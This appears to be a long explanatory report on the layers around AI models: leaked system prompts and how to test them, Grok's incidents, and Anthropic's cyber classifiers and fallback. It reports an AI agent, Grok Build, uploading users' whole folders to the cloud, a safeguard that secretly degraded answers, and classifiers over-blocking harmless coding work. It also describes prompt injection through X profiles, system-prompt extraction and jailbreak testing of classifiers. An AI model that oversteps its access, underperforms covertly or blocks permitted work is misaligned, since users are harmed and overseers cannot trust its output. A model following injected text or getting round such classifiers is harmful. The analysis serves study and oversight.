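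The code defines 43 tools, but the harness loads some of their descriptions only when the model needs them. A user who extracts the prompt at the start of a session could therefore miss tools added later, even if the model recites the prompt perfectly.

When the model requests several tool calls at once, the harness can run those that only read files in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer's operating system) one at a time. It treats a new tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless the tool's programmer marks it as safe. The harness has no automatic check for a model that keeps repeating itself, so the user has to notice.

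Claude Code can also start sub-agents. Each gets its own copy of the context, and the harness suppresses the usual permission dialogs. The sub-agents return their findings in notification blocks, and the main agent combines these findings before assigning the next stage of work. The user sees one assistant but may be reading output from several contexts, each with separate instructions.

None of this could be learned from the model's weights, and very little of it appears in a recited prompt. But it describes only one version. Barbaste and colleagues had no code newer than the March version, and they warn that version 2.1.206, which Anthropic was shipping by July, may differ.

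### Testing whether a leak is genuine

Bing Chat, WhatsApp and Claude Code are unusually well-established cases because the companies confirmed them. The Internet Archive also holds evidence for WhatsApp. Its 9 October copy of the account-deletion page contains the note, but its 18 October copy does not. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that journalists checked the archived code themselves. Without a confirmation or an archived copy, readers have to rely on weaker tests.

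One way to check a leaked prompt is to see whether independent copies agree. Patsakis and colleagues found 29 groups of near-duplicates in their collection, covering 66 files. The other 341 files had no match, so nobody can check them this way. Agreement is also weaker evidence if two collectors took their text from the same post. It may not show which model a prompt belongs to, either, because prompts captured on the same day for an Opus and a Sonnet model can be almost identical.

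Leaked prompts can be compared with official text only where a company publishes some, and the comparison tests only the part that was already public. The high containment scores for four of the Claude pairs are little direct evidence about the other 17,000 or so words in each leak, since a sensible forger would start by pasting in the published prompt. But inventing a tool manual of that length would take a lot of work for an unclear reward, so errors or outdated passages are more likely than outright forgery.

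A third test is behaviour. The skateboarding axolotl that confirmed one of Anthropic's published rules would have been just as good a test of a leaked one. The strength of such a match depends on how likely the behaviour would be without the rule:

odds that the rule is in use, after a match = odds before × P(match, with the rule) / P(match, without it)

Suppose a model follows an odd rule 90% of the time when the rule is in its context and would behave that way only 1% of the time otherwise. Seeing the behavior once multiplies the odds that the rule is in its context by 90. If the rule is to be polite, and the model would be polite 80% of the time anyway, one polite response multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Testers should therefore test a leak's strangest lines. They should also do so soon, because a widely circulated leak can end up in the training data of later models, which could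 then reproduce its phrases without having them in context.

Even a distinctive opening line can give the wrong idea of which product a system prompt came from. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, an independent coding agent, presents itself as Claude Code when it runs on a Claude subscription, including in the first line of its system prompt. Someone who intercepted that prompt could easily attribute it to Anthropic's program.

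A text can pass all these tests and still be incomplete. Readers can't reliably tell whether a recited prompt includes everything in the real one, and it can't include a note that the product inserts only when a certain question comes up. Code can be incomplete too. Codex is open source, but by July 2026 it was fetching each model's prompts from OpenAI's server as it ran and using the copy in its code only as a backup. Mistral's Vibe picks among experimental variants of its prompt, so two people with the same version may get different instructions. A rule's absence from a leak is therefore poor evidence that the product lacks it.

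Leaked prompts are just as uncertain a guide to when a prompt changed. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added or removed between one official Claude prompt and the next, and found an average of about 1,300 for Sonnet and 1,400 for Opus. In a series of only leaked Claude prompts, the average was about 15,000. Larger changes are expected because the leaked texts are longer, but the researchers attribute the gap to instability in the record of leaks and warn against using that record as a history of the product. If one collector captures the tool descriptions and the next doesn't, a comparison will show thousands of words as deleted even though Anthropic kept them.

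Readers also can't tell from a leaked prompt how it affects the model's answers. The Sydney rules called for positive and engaging replies, but within about a week of the launch Bing Chat was threatening some users and declaring love to a journalist. The effect of scaffolding is also hard to judge from leaked code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with different versions of Claude Code. The model passed 35 or 36 tasks in the standard setup, and between 34 and 37 with the file-editing tools removed, with the shell removed, or with a release from a year earlier. A test of 45 tasks would miss small differences, but someone who had read about all 43 tools in the leaked code would probably have expected large ones.

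## Grok's public incidents and xAI's published prompts

Outsiders have had several chances to see how hidden instructions affect the answers of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Grok is available through a website and an app, and it also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, to anyone who writes @grok in a post. When a change to that bot goes wrong, thousands of people see the results within hours, and reporters can test them the same day. Other chatbots fail mostly in private conversations, so Grok's long public record is only weak evidence that it fails more often.

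### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Users could read its reasoning, the working that the model writes out before it answers. Within a week, some who asked for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X found an order in that working: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Reason (2025) carried the wording, from a Business Insider report. The user who posted it on X placed it in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, according to the Latin Times. Grok could presumably still find the articles, but it had instructions to disregard them.

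Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction on Sunday 23 February. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports Babuschkin's explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that xAI removed it as soon as users complained, and that Musk was not involved. The line could have affected Grok 3 for at most six days. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes one successful attempt to reproduce the behaviour, but Grok was mentioning Trump again by that Sunday morning.

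The evidence that the prompt was responsible is about as good as outsiders ever get. Users read the instruction, reporters saw its effect appear and disappear, and Babuschkin admitted something that embarrassed his company. His word is the only evidence of who added the line and why.

xAI had already used the prompt for a repair that week. Grok had named Trump when users asked who deserved the death penalty, and the company added a line to stop it from answering. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), a permanent fix was to follow once engineers found the cause.

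In April, Grok's answers about disinformation changed again. The Decoder's reporter found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now called the question inconclusive, however he phrased it. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports xAI's statement that the prompt had not changed, and suggests fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities instead. When someone asked xAI to disclose such controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". If both models had named Musk and Trump before, retraining would have meant changing each model's weights, whereas a change to one shared layer could have affected both at once. Search results could also explain the change, since by April the web held weeks of articles about Grok's earlier answers.

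### May 2025: South Africa in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, people who tagged Grok about other subjects received replies about "white genocide", a far-right claim about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. They had asked about things like how often HBO had changed its name, a baseball player's salary and a picture of a dog. Grok often answered the question and then brought up the claim. If a user complained, it apologised and returned to the topic. This went on "for a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Someone then deleted many of the replies.

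xAI responded late on Thursday. It blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, made at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person responsible.

The independent evidence for this account is thinner than in February. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the new instructions, and it told several users that it had been instructed to treat "white genocide" as real. But it denied being programmed to promote the idea when CNBC asked, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Because these answers conflict, Grok's statements are weak evidence for either claim.

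Two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media argued that anyone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeats the argument but also describes another way to get a similar result. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with the internal activity for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. When a user asked it how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Grok's replies looked much the same from the outside. Grok also mentioned its instructions, which makes a system prompt edit more likely, though users' leading questions could have elicited those mentions.

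On 15 May, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, and attributed the figure to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the same edit was responsible, because the text Grok gave Tufekci called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. That is possible, but the South Africa replies had stopped the day before. Grok's regular instructions are another possible cause. The prompts xAI published that week describe Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from The Verge.

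xAI made three promises in its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since whoever made the May edit had got around the existing process. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed.

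### July 2025: old instructions return

Less than two months after these promises, Grok began praising Hitler. On 8 July it posted antisemitic replies on X, sometimes without provocation, and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A fuller explanation followed late on Friday 11 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

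*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces that statement in full. In it, xAI traced the problem to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that was "independent of the underlying language model". An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had caused the software to append obsolete instructions to what the bot received. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, some 16 hours later. In the notation introduced earlier, xAI put the fault in *A*, the step that assembles the context, and not in *f*.

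To find the harmful lines, engineers ran the bot with parts of the instructions removed and compared its answers. They settled on three: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response, and an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". The second is probably the easiest to connect with the result, because a bot that reflects the tone of an extremist thread will write another extremist post.

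xAI's explanation is specific enough to test, but the published prompts didn't confirm it. On 10 July, before xAI's statement, Willison guessed at the cause in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. He picked two lines from the official repository, including one that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI then blamed different lines, including one about offending people that Willison found had never appeared in the repository's history, so relying on the repository had led him to the wrong lines. Grok 4, which xAI launched that week, still had the "politically incorrect" line in its prompt but did not produce a similar outbreak. It is a different model, so this only slightly favours xAI's version.

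The programmer Ian Bicking made a more basic objection. He argued that a small prompt edit can't turn other companies' models to Nazism, so xAI must have been lax about safety in the model itself, even if the edit triggered the behaviour. This seems right but incomplete. The obsolete instructions may explain why the trouble started on 8 July, but a full explanation also depends on how the model's weights respond to those instructions. xAI's claim that no other Grok service misbehaved is consistent with both views. Someone with the weights could settle much of the question by running the listed instructions on Grok's model and on a competitor's, with the same extremist threads as input.

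Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on Grok's post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves), sued the company in June 2026. He alleges that he warned its leaders about insufficient safeguards, including against discriminatory behaviour, and that xAI fired him in 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety findings. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, notes that xAI had not responded publicly. If Kim is right, his account gives some support to Bicking's suspicion, though safeguards can be built into a model's weights or added around them.

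The measures xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure. Reviewing edits to the prompt would not necessarily catch a code update that brought back old text. As for monitoring, staff noticed the bad replies in the morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later, according to xAI's timeline. xAI said its repairs included new monitoring systems and release checks.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

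In the same week, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, Grok displayed a caption saying it was considering Musk's views. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel".

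Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same behaviour on his first attempt and could see Grok searching for Musk's posts on the subject. He asked Grok for its system prompt and the description of its search tool to check the obvious explanation, an instruction to defer to Musk. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt called for sources that represent all sides of controversial questions.

Willison's best guess was that Grok needed no instruction to search for Musk's views. The prompt identifies the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and its training data includes the fact that Musk owns xAI. On this explanation, when Grok is asked for an opinion it doesn't have, it searches for the opinion of someone it could plausibly speak for. Other responses support this explanation. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should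 support, rather than whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a question about the best type of mango did not trigger a search for Musk.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. By then it had already added a comment to its published prompt that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In the meantime it told Grok, through the prompt, to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

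The behaviour therefore depended on the prompt for the name "Grok", on the weights for the association between Grok and Musk, and on the scaffolding for a search tool. Someone with only the weights could have found the association, but would have had to supply the name and the tool to see the behaviour.

The same statement also covered another fault. Within a week of the 8 July incident, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname got the answer "MechaHitler", because the model had searched the web and found jokes about that incident. xAI added a line telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

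### The repository's record

Anthropic had been publishing its system prompts for nine months when xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, but some coverage treated xAI's decision as a first. *xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts*, for example, calls it "unprecedented", though it also mentions that Anthropic publishes prompts. Unlike Anthropic, xAI provided a public Git record of each edit. Willison later had to build a similar record for Claude's prompts himself.

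The repository holds templates, and the software fills in their gaps for each conversation. The *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists prompts for the Grok 3 assistant, the bot on X, the summaries in DeepSearch (Grok's research mode), and a feature that explains posts. xAI added Grok 4's prompt in July 2025.

For a time, xAI kept its published prompts reasonably current. In the days after the July incident, it removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the Grok 3 prompt and published its changes for Grok 4, including a later addition of three words. But employees copied the prompts by hand, and Willison urged xAI to have its systems publish each new prompt automatically. By the end of May 2026, the latest change was six months old and SourcePulse rated the project "Inactive". In April, a collection called *System Prompts Leaks* already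 had a prompt for Grok 4.2, described as xAI's latest model, so the leaks were a better source of current text.

How closely xAI's published prompts matched the ones Grok ran varied by date. In January 2026 the two were probably close in meaning, judging by Zheng and colleagues' comparison of a recited prompt with the official one. In July 2025 the published prompts lacked the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Those lines came from code, and a repository of templates doesn't include the code that combines the templates with other text. The May 2025 prompt can't be checked against a published version because xAI published its prompts only after removing the political instruction, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found no trace of the instruction in the files.

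xAI's disclosures have other gaps. Some time after the July incident, Grok's website accidentally exposed prompts for its personas, including a romantic companion, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes them, but SourcePulse's list of the official files does not include them. The repository also has nothing about the controls that Babuschkin was asked to disclose, such as fine-tuning.

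### Failures in 2026

Around the turn of the year, in the worst Grok scandal since July 2025, Grok edited photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, record arrests of users and lawsuits against xAI. Nobody has publicly identified which layer was responsible. Training, a weak classifier or the lack of one could each have allowed the edits.

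The clearest case involved scaffolding. In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent, could upload the entire folder in which they ran it to the company's cloud storage. One user ran it in a home directory and watched it upload passwords, private keys and family photographs. Inspecting Grok's weights would not have revealed this, because the harness sent the files. xAI turned the uploads off, promised to delete the data and published the tool's source code without its earlier history. Willison, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, found remnants of the upload feature in that code, including a function that now only returns an error. Outsiders could therefore read what remained of the faulty component.

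On 11 August the cause was text that users had put in their X profiles. They got Grok to repeat it, including a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports. Grok's account blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat only as information. "Glitch" understates the problem, because the weakness was old. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, and that attackers could use those details to target particular people. A few months later, another user planted a post on X that made Grok answer a nonsense word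 with a haiku.

A week after the profile posts, some people on Grok's website began receiving incoherent paragraphs. Starting a new session often helped. Sizov (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relays TechCrunch's findings that Grok's account on X was unaffected and that TechCrunch reporters couldn't reproduce the fault. A post from Grok's account described it as a rare, temporary generation failure. A fault in the software that runs the model seems more likely than a bad instruction, since a model given a badly written prompt usually still writes coherent sentences, but xAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

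By October, users could no longer tell from the name Grok whose weights they were using. Musk announced that Grok Bot, an agent for office work, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, depending on which was likely to give the best result (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Someone with a full copy of Grok's weights would therefore still lack the models used for some of Grok Bot's tasks.

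### What a sudden change can reveal

A behaviour that appears overnight and disappears by evening can come from training, because a company can load new weights it has already trained, see the complaints and reload the old ones. To users, this would look just like editing a prompt and then reversing the edit. After the May incident, many people ruled out training because the behaviour came and went so quickly. They were nearly right, since a company can't retrain a large model and then train the fault out again within a few hours.

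An adapter, a steering vector, a code change and a poisoned web page can also be added and removed within hours. A quick reversal is about as likely with any of these as with an edited prompt, so under the odds formula used earlier for leaks, it hardly changes the odds between them. The prompt is still the best first guess because companies edit prompts so often. Better evidence comes from where else the behaviour appears and what traces it leaves.

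| What changed | Where the effect should appear | What outsiders might find |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, swapped for another set | Every product that uses the new set | The same behaviour through the API |
| System prompt | One product | The wording, if the model recites it |
| Code that assembles the context | One product, perhaps only some requests | The wording, but no matching edit in a published prompt |
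| Retrieved text | Conversations in which the product finds that text | The page, post or profile itself |
| Adapter or steering vector | Wherever the operator applies it | Changed behaviour, but no wording to recite |

Outsiders had different evidence for each incident. Users had the prompt's wording in February 2025 and, in August 2026, the profiles they had written themselves. For May 2025 they had only an unreliable bot's recitation of its instructions, and for July 2025 a list of lines that xAI supplied. On 8 July, a reporter could have tested xAI's claim that its other services were fine by sending the same extremist threads to Grok through the API. After xAI switched the bot off and removed the code, nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison.

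Stopping a behaviour with a prompt edit is poor evidence that an earlier prompt edit caused it. xAI attributed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions to the model, yet it addressed them within days by adding a sentence to the prompt. It handled the death-penalty answers the same way.

The public record doesn't identify who made these changes. Babuschkin described the person responsible in February without naming them, xAI has not said who made the May change, and in its July statement it mentioned an update but not who wrote it. The public edit history only shows who copied a prompt to GitHub, not who changed the prompt Grok was running.

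## Safety classifiers and automatic model switching

Users caught several of Grok's faults because the bot recited the instructions behind them. A safety classifier usually adds nothing to the context, so the model has no instructions to recite. Users may see an answer stop or another model take over, but they depend on the company's disclosures to learn more. Anthropic disclosed a good deal when it made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, because, as Goldman reported, it had at first considered models of that class too dangerous to release.

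### A probe, then a second model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage check for cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a small program that screens all traffic by reading the model's activations during each conversation. The probe sends suspicious conversations to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to judge such material. The system uses the combined results of both stages to decide whether to block the conversation.

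A probe can be very simple. In the plainest design, engineers take the activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ at one stage of the model and compute a single number:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Developers set the probe's numbers *w* and *b* by running many harmful and harmless conversations through the model and adjusting the numbers until the harmful ones score high. The probe then flags any conversation that scores above a chosen threshold as suspicious. Anthropic's probe may be more elaborate. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The second stage takes much more because a whole language model has to read the conversation, so it makes sense to run it only on conversations the probe flags.

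To illustrate how the stages combine, suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and that the probe flags 99% of those and 5% of the rest (all of these numbers are invented). The second model then checks about 51,000 requests instead of a million. If it blocks 95% of the harmful requests it checks and 2% of the harmless ones, the system stops about 940 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks are mistakes, even though it wrongly blocks only one harmless request in a thousand, because harmful requests are so rare.

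To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a safeguard) that worried it most. It also used automated attackers to generate new attacks, which it added to the training data. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because it considers them the most likely route to widespread abuse.

A probe works only on the model it was made for, because another model's activations follow different patterns. When Anthropic ran a public contest on Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, it could reuse the second-stage classifier but had to train a new probe. The gate *G*, defined earlier, takes activations as an input along with the text. Someone with a copy of Fable's weights could compute those activations exactly, but would still lack the probe's parameters, the threshold and the second-stage classifier.

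Where to put the threshold is a policy decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

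*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes another check, which runs after the model answers. Anthropic's software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude itself to assess the conversation's safety. Claude returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Anthropic has used the method since June and credits it with revealing large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

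### What happens after a flag

What happens when a classifier flags a request depends on how someone reaches the model. Claude's apps switch models and show a notice, while the API returns a refusal unless the programmer has set up a fallback. At Fable's launch, the substitute was Opus 4.8, and the API gave a category for each refusal. In some other Anthropic interfaces, fallback was always on, and the software recorded an event each time it happened.

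After a single flag, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1. Switching back may not help, because the request that triggered the classifier is still in the context and can trigger it again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. A user who overlooks the notice and the labels could keep using Opus without realizing it and blame Fable for the results.

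### Two products from one set of weights

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, but Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. A difference between the two products on the same test should therefore come from the layers around the weights.

ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, shows what models can do without safeguards. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build a working attack. An automatic checker awards up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. In those runs, the harness told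 the model to keep trying if it gave up early. Without that prompt, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags captured | 10.75 | No score published | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147, attempts that produced a full exploit | 88.4% | No score published | 8.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
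| SWE-bench Pro, software repairs | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified, use of a desktop computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Anthropic infers that Fable 5 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but reports no cyber scores for Fable 5 in the card that would test this. Anthropic says it left them out because its classifiers fired consistently in every cyber evaluation, so Opus 4.8 would be performing the tasks.

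For ExploitBench, the inference is nearly right. If the three unflagged episodes had earned the Mythos average and the other 407 the Opus average, Fable 5 would have scored about 5.60, barely above Opus 4.8. But the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an episode. In the product, the stronger model would have worked until then, and Opus 4.8 would have continued from whatever it had found. Fable 5's real score could therefore be somewhat higher than 5.60. Anthropic could have measured it by running the test with fallback on.

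On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks in a text-only command window, a safeguard fired in 20.9% of Fable's trials and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable's overall score was 84.3%. If the uninterrupted trials matched the Mythos average of 88%, the interrupted ones must have averaged about 70%, well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 gets on the whole test. Either the classifiers fired mostly on the hardest tasks, or switching models partway through a task hurts performance.

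The two products perform almost identically on SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified. Someone who ran the weights without classifiers would accurately predict Fable 5's performance on software repairs but greatly overestimate its performance on browser exploits.

The comparison also assumes that users aren't trying to bypass the gate. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to, it took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious agent task, but not reliably through a whole one. In the public contest on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one fairly simple task. Contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as much as a real attacker could.

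Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards. A block presumably ended the attempt in the Fable 5 test, but in the app a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, where the same attacker completed most of its tasks. The classifiers therefore restrict access to the abilities that Mythos-class weights add, while a determined user can still get what Opus 4.8 would provide.

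The classifiers also changed within weeks. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same, but trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could easily have found the Fable 5 that returned on 1 July worse than the one launched on 9 June, though the name was the same.

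### Tests with the safeguards on

Most of the card's evidence about Claude's behaviour concerns the bare model. In Anthropic's main audit of Mythos 5, another AI model played a user and tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 2,900 investigations. Anthropic also ran about 440 investigations on each of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 with the layers in place. Each model ran behind the classifiers that Anthropic was using in early June, and Fable 5 could fall back to another model as it does in the product. The investigator, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to help with anything, could take at most 50 actions and only attempted misuse.

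Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. But requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus in more than half of the transcripts, so its score reflects both models and the mechanism that switches between them.

In the main audit, the bare Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to misuse as Opus 4.8. A plain mixture of the two should have done about as well as either, which suggests that the extra classifiers account for Fable's advantage. Perhaps each switch disrupts an attack in progress. The comparison is only approximate because the two audits used different investigators and limits.

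Anthropic acknowledges in its risk assessment that Fable's behaviour will generally be a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The proportions must vary widely between users, so no single test score describes Fable's behaviour for all of them. A novelist probably gets Mythos 5 nearly all the time, while a penetration tester may mostly get Opus 4.8 under the Fable name.

### The safeguard without a notice

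The fallback to Opus comes with a notice, but Anthropic at first planned to give none for requests aimed at frontier language model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips that run them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

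Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, because of changes to the prompt, steering vectors or adapters. None of these would have been visible in the stored weights.

This safeguard is easy to confuse with Anthropic's separate one against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. The original card listed the distillation safeguard among the visible ones, with those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It is also easy to confuse the original method with the revised one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would switch to a less capable model for someone building their own AI. The original card explicitly ruled this out, and the switch came in only with the revised policy.

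Anthropic estimated that 0.03% of traffic would be weakened, and expected those requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been weakened. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but the weakened requests could still have been a large part of an AI laboratory's work.

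In its revised card, Anthropic refers to the version of the safeguard "we launched", so some users probably received weakened answers for a day or more. Anthropic also reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what looked like distress, which it tracked as a possible welfare concern. The launched version did not increase those signs. The episode suggests that weakening a model while it runs is technically awkward, and that a clumsy attempt could be noticeable in the model's reasoning.

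The reversal took about two days. Anthropic promised a visible safeguard on 10 June, the day after the release, and rewrote the card on 11 June. The card's main text now contains the new policy, and its list of changes includes a note that an earlier version existed.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and explained its reasoning in a post on X quoted by Willison (2026). The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. The safeguard has to withstand this probing, which takes time to get right. If the safeguard is invisible, people can't easily tell which attempts got through. Anthropic argued that it could therefore target a narrower set of requests, release the model sooner and cause very few false positives.

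The argument about probing is sound but limited, and Anthropic's later conduct fits it. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reports that the company expected the visible version to catch more harmless requests, because it had to flag a broader range of them. The change the critics won therefore came with a drawback for people doing ordinary machine-learning work.

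Anthropic also cited national security to WIRED, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips and so erode an American advantage. That is a reason to limit such requests, but a visible refusal would limit them too.

Will Brown, research lead at the open-source AI company Prime Intellect, told WIRED that developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because they would have received no notice when a safeguard fired. He also mentioned outside firms that test models for safety and reliability. If a firm's requests resembled frontier AI development, it could have measured the weakened model and published the result as Fable 5's.

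Others objected to Anthropic's position as much as to the secrecy. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, the data scientist who had tested Grok 4 on Musk's opinions, as arguing that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the claim that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get a less capable assistant for the AI part of their work. Making the safeguard visible answers Brown's objection but does little to address Howard's or Neyshabur's, since the restriction remains. Willison welcomed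 the change and wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have been hard to check under the hidden policy. Users who see a notice can complain if it was a mistake, and enough complaints will show that a classifier is too broad. A researcher who got a wrongly weakened answer without a notice would have had no reason to complain about a safeguard, so Anthropic would have had to find the safeguard's errors without user reports, and outsiders would have had to trust its estimate.

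The announcement also affected people whose answers the safeguard never changed. Language models often give poor answers to hard questions about training infrastructure. Once Anthropic had said that it might weaken such answers on purpose, users could not easily tell whether a poor answer was deliberate, and finding out could take a very large number of repeated tests.

Secrecy probably works least well against the best-equipped targets. A rival laboratory could send the same problem through several accounts, phrase it as unrelated homework, or check Claude's work against another model's. A small research group would be more likely to accept the weak answer. Hiding the safeguard would still have made it harder to get around, but small groups would have borne more of the burden.

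### ChatGPT's routers

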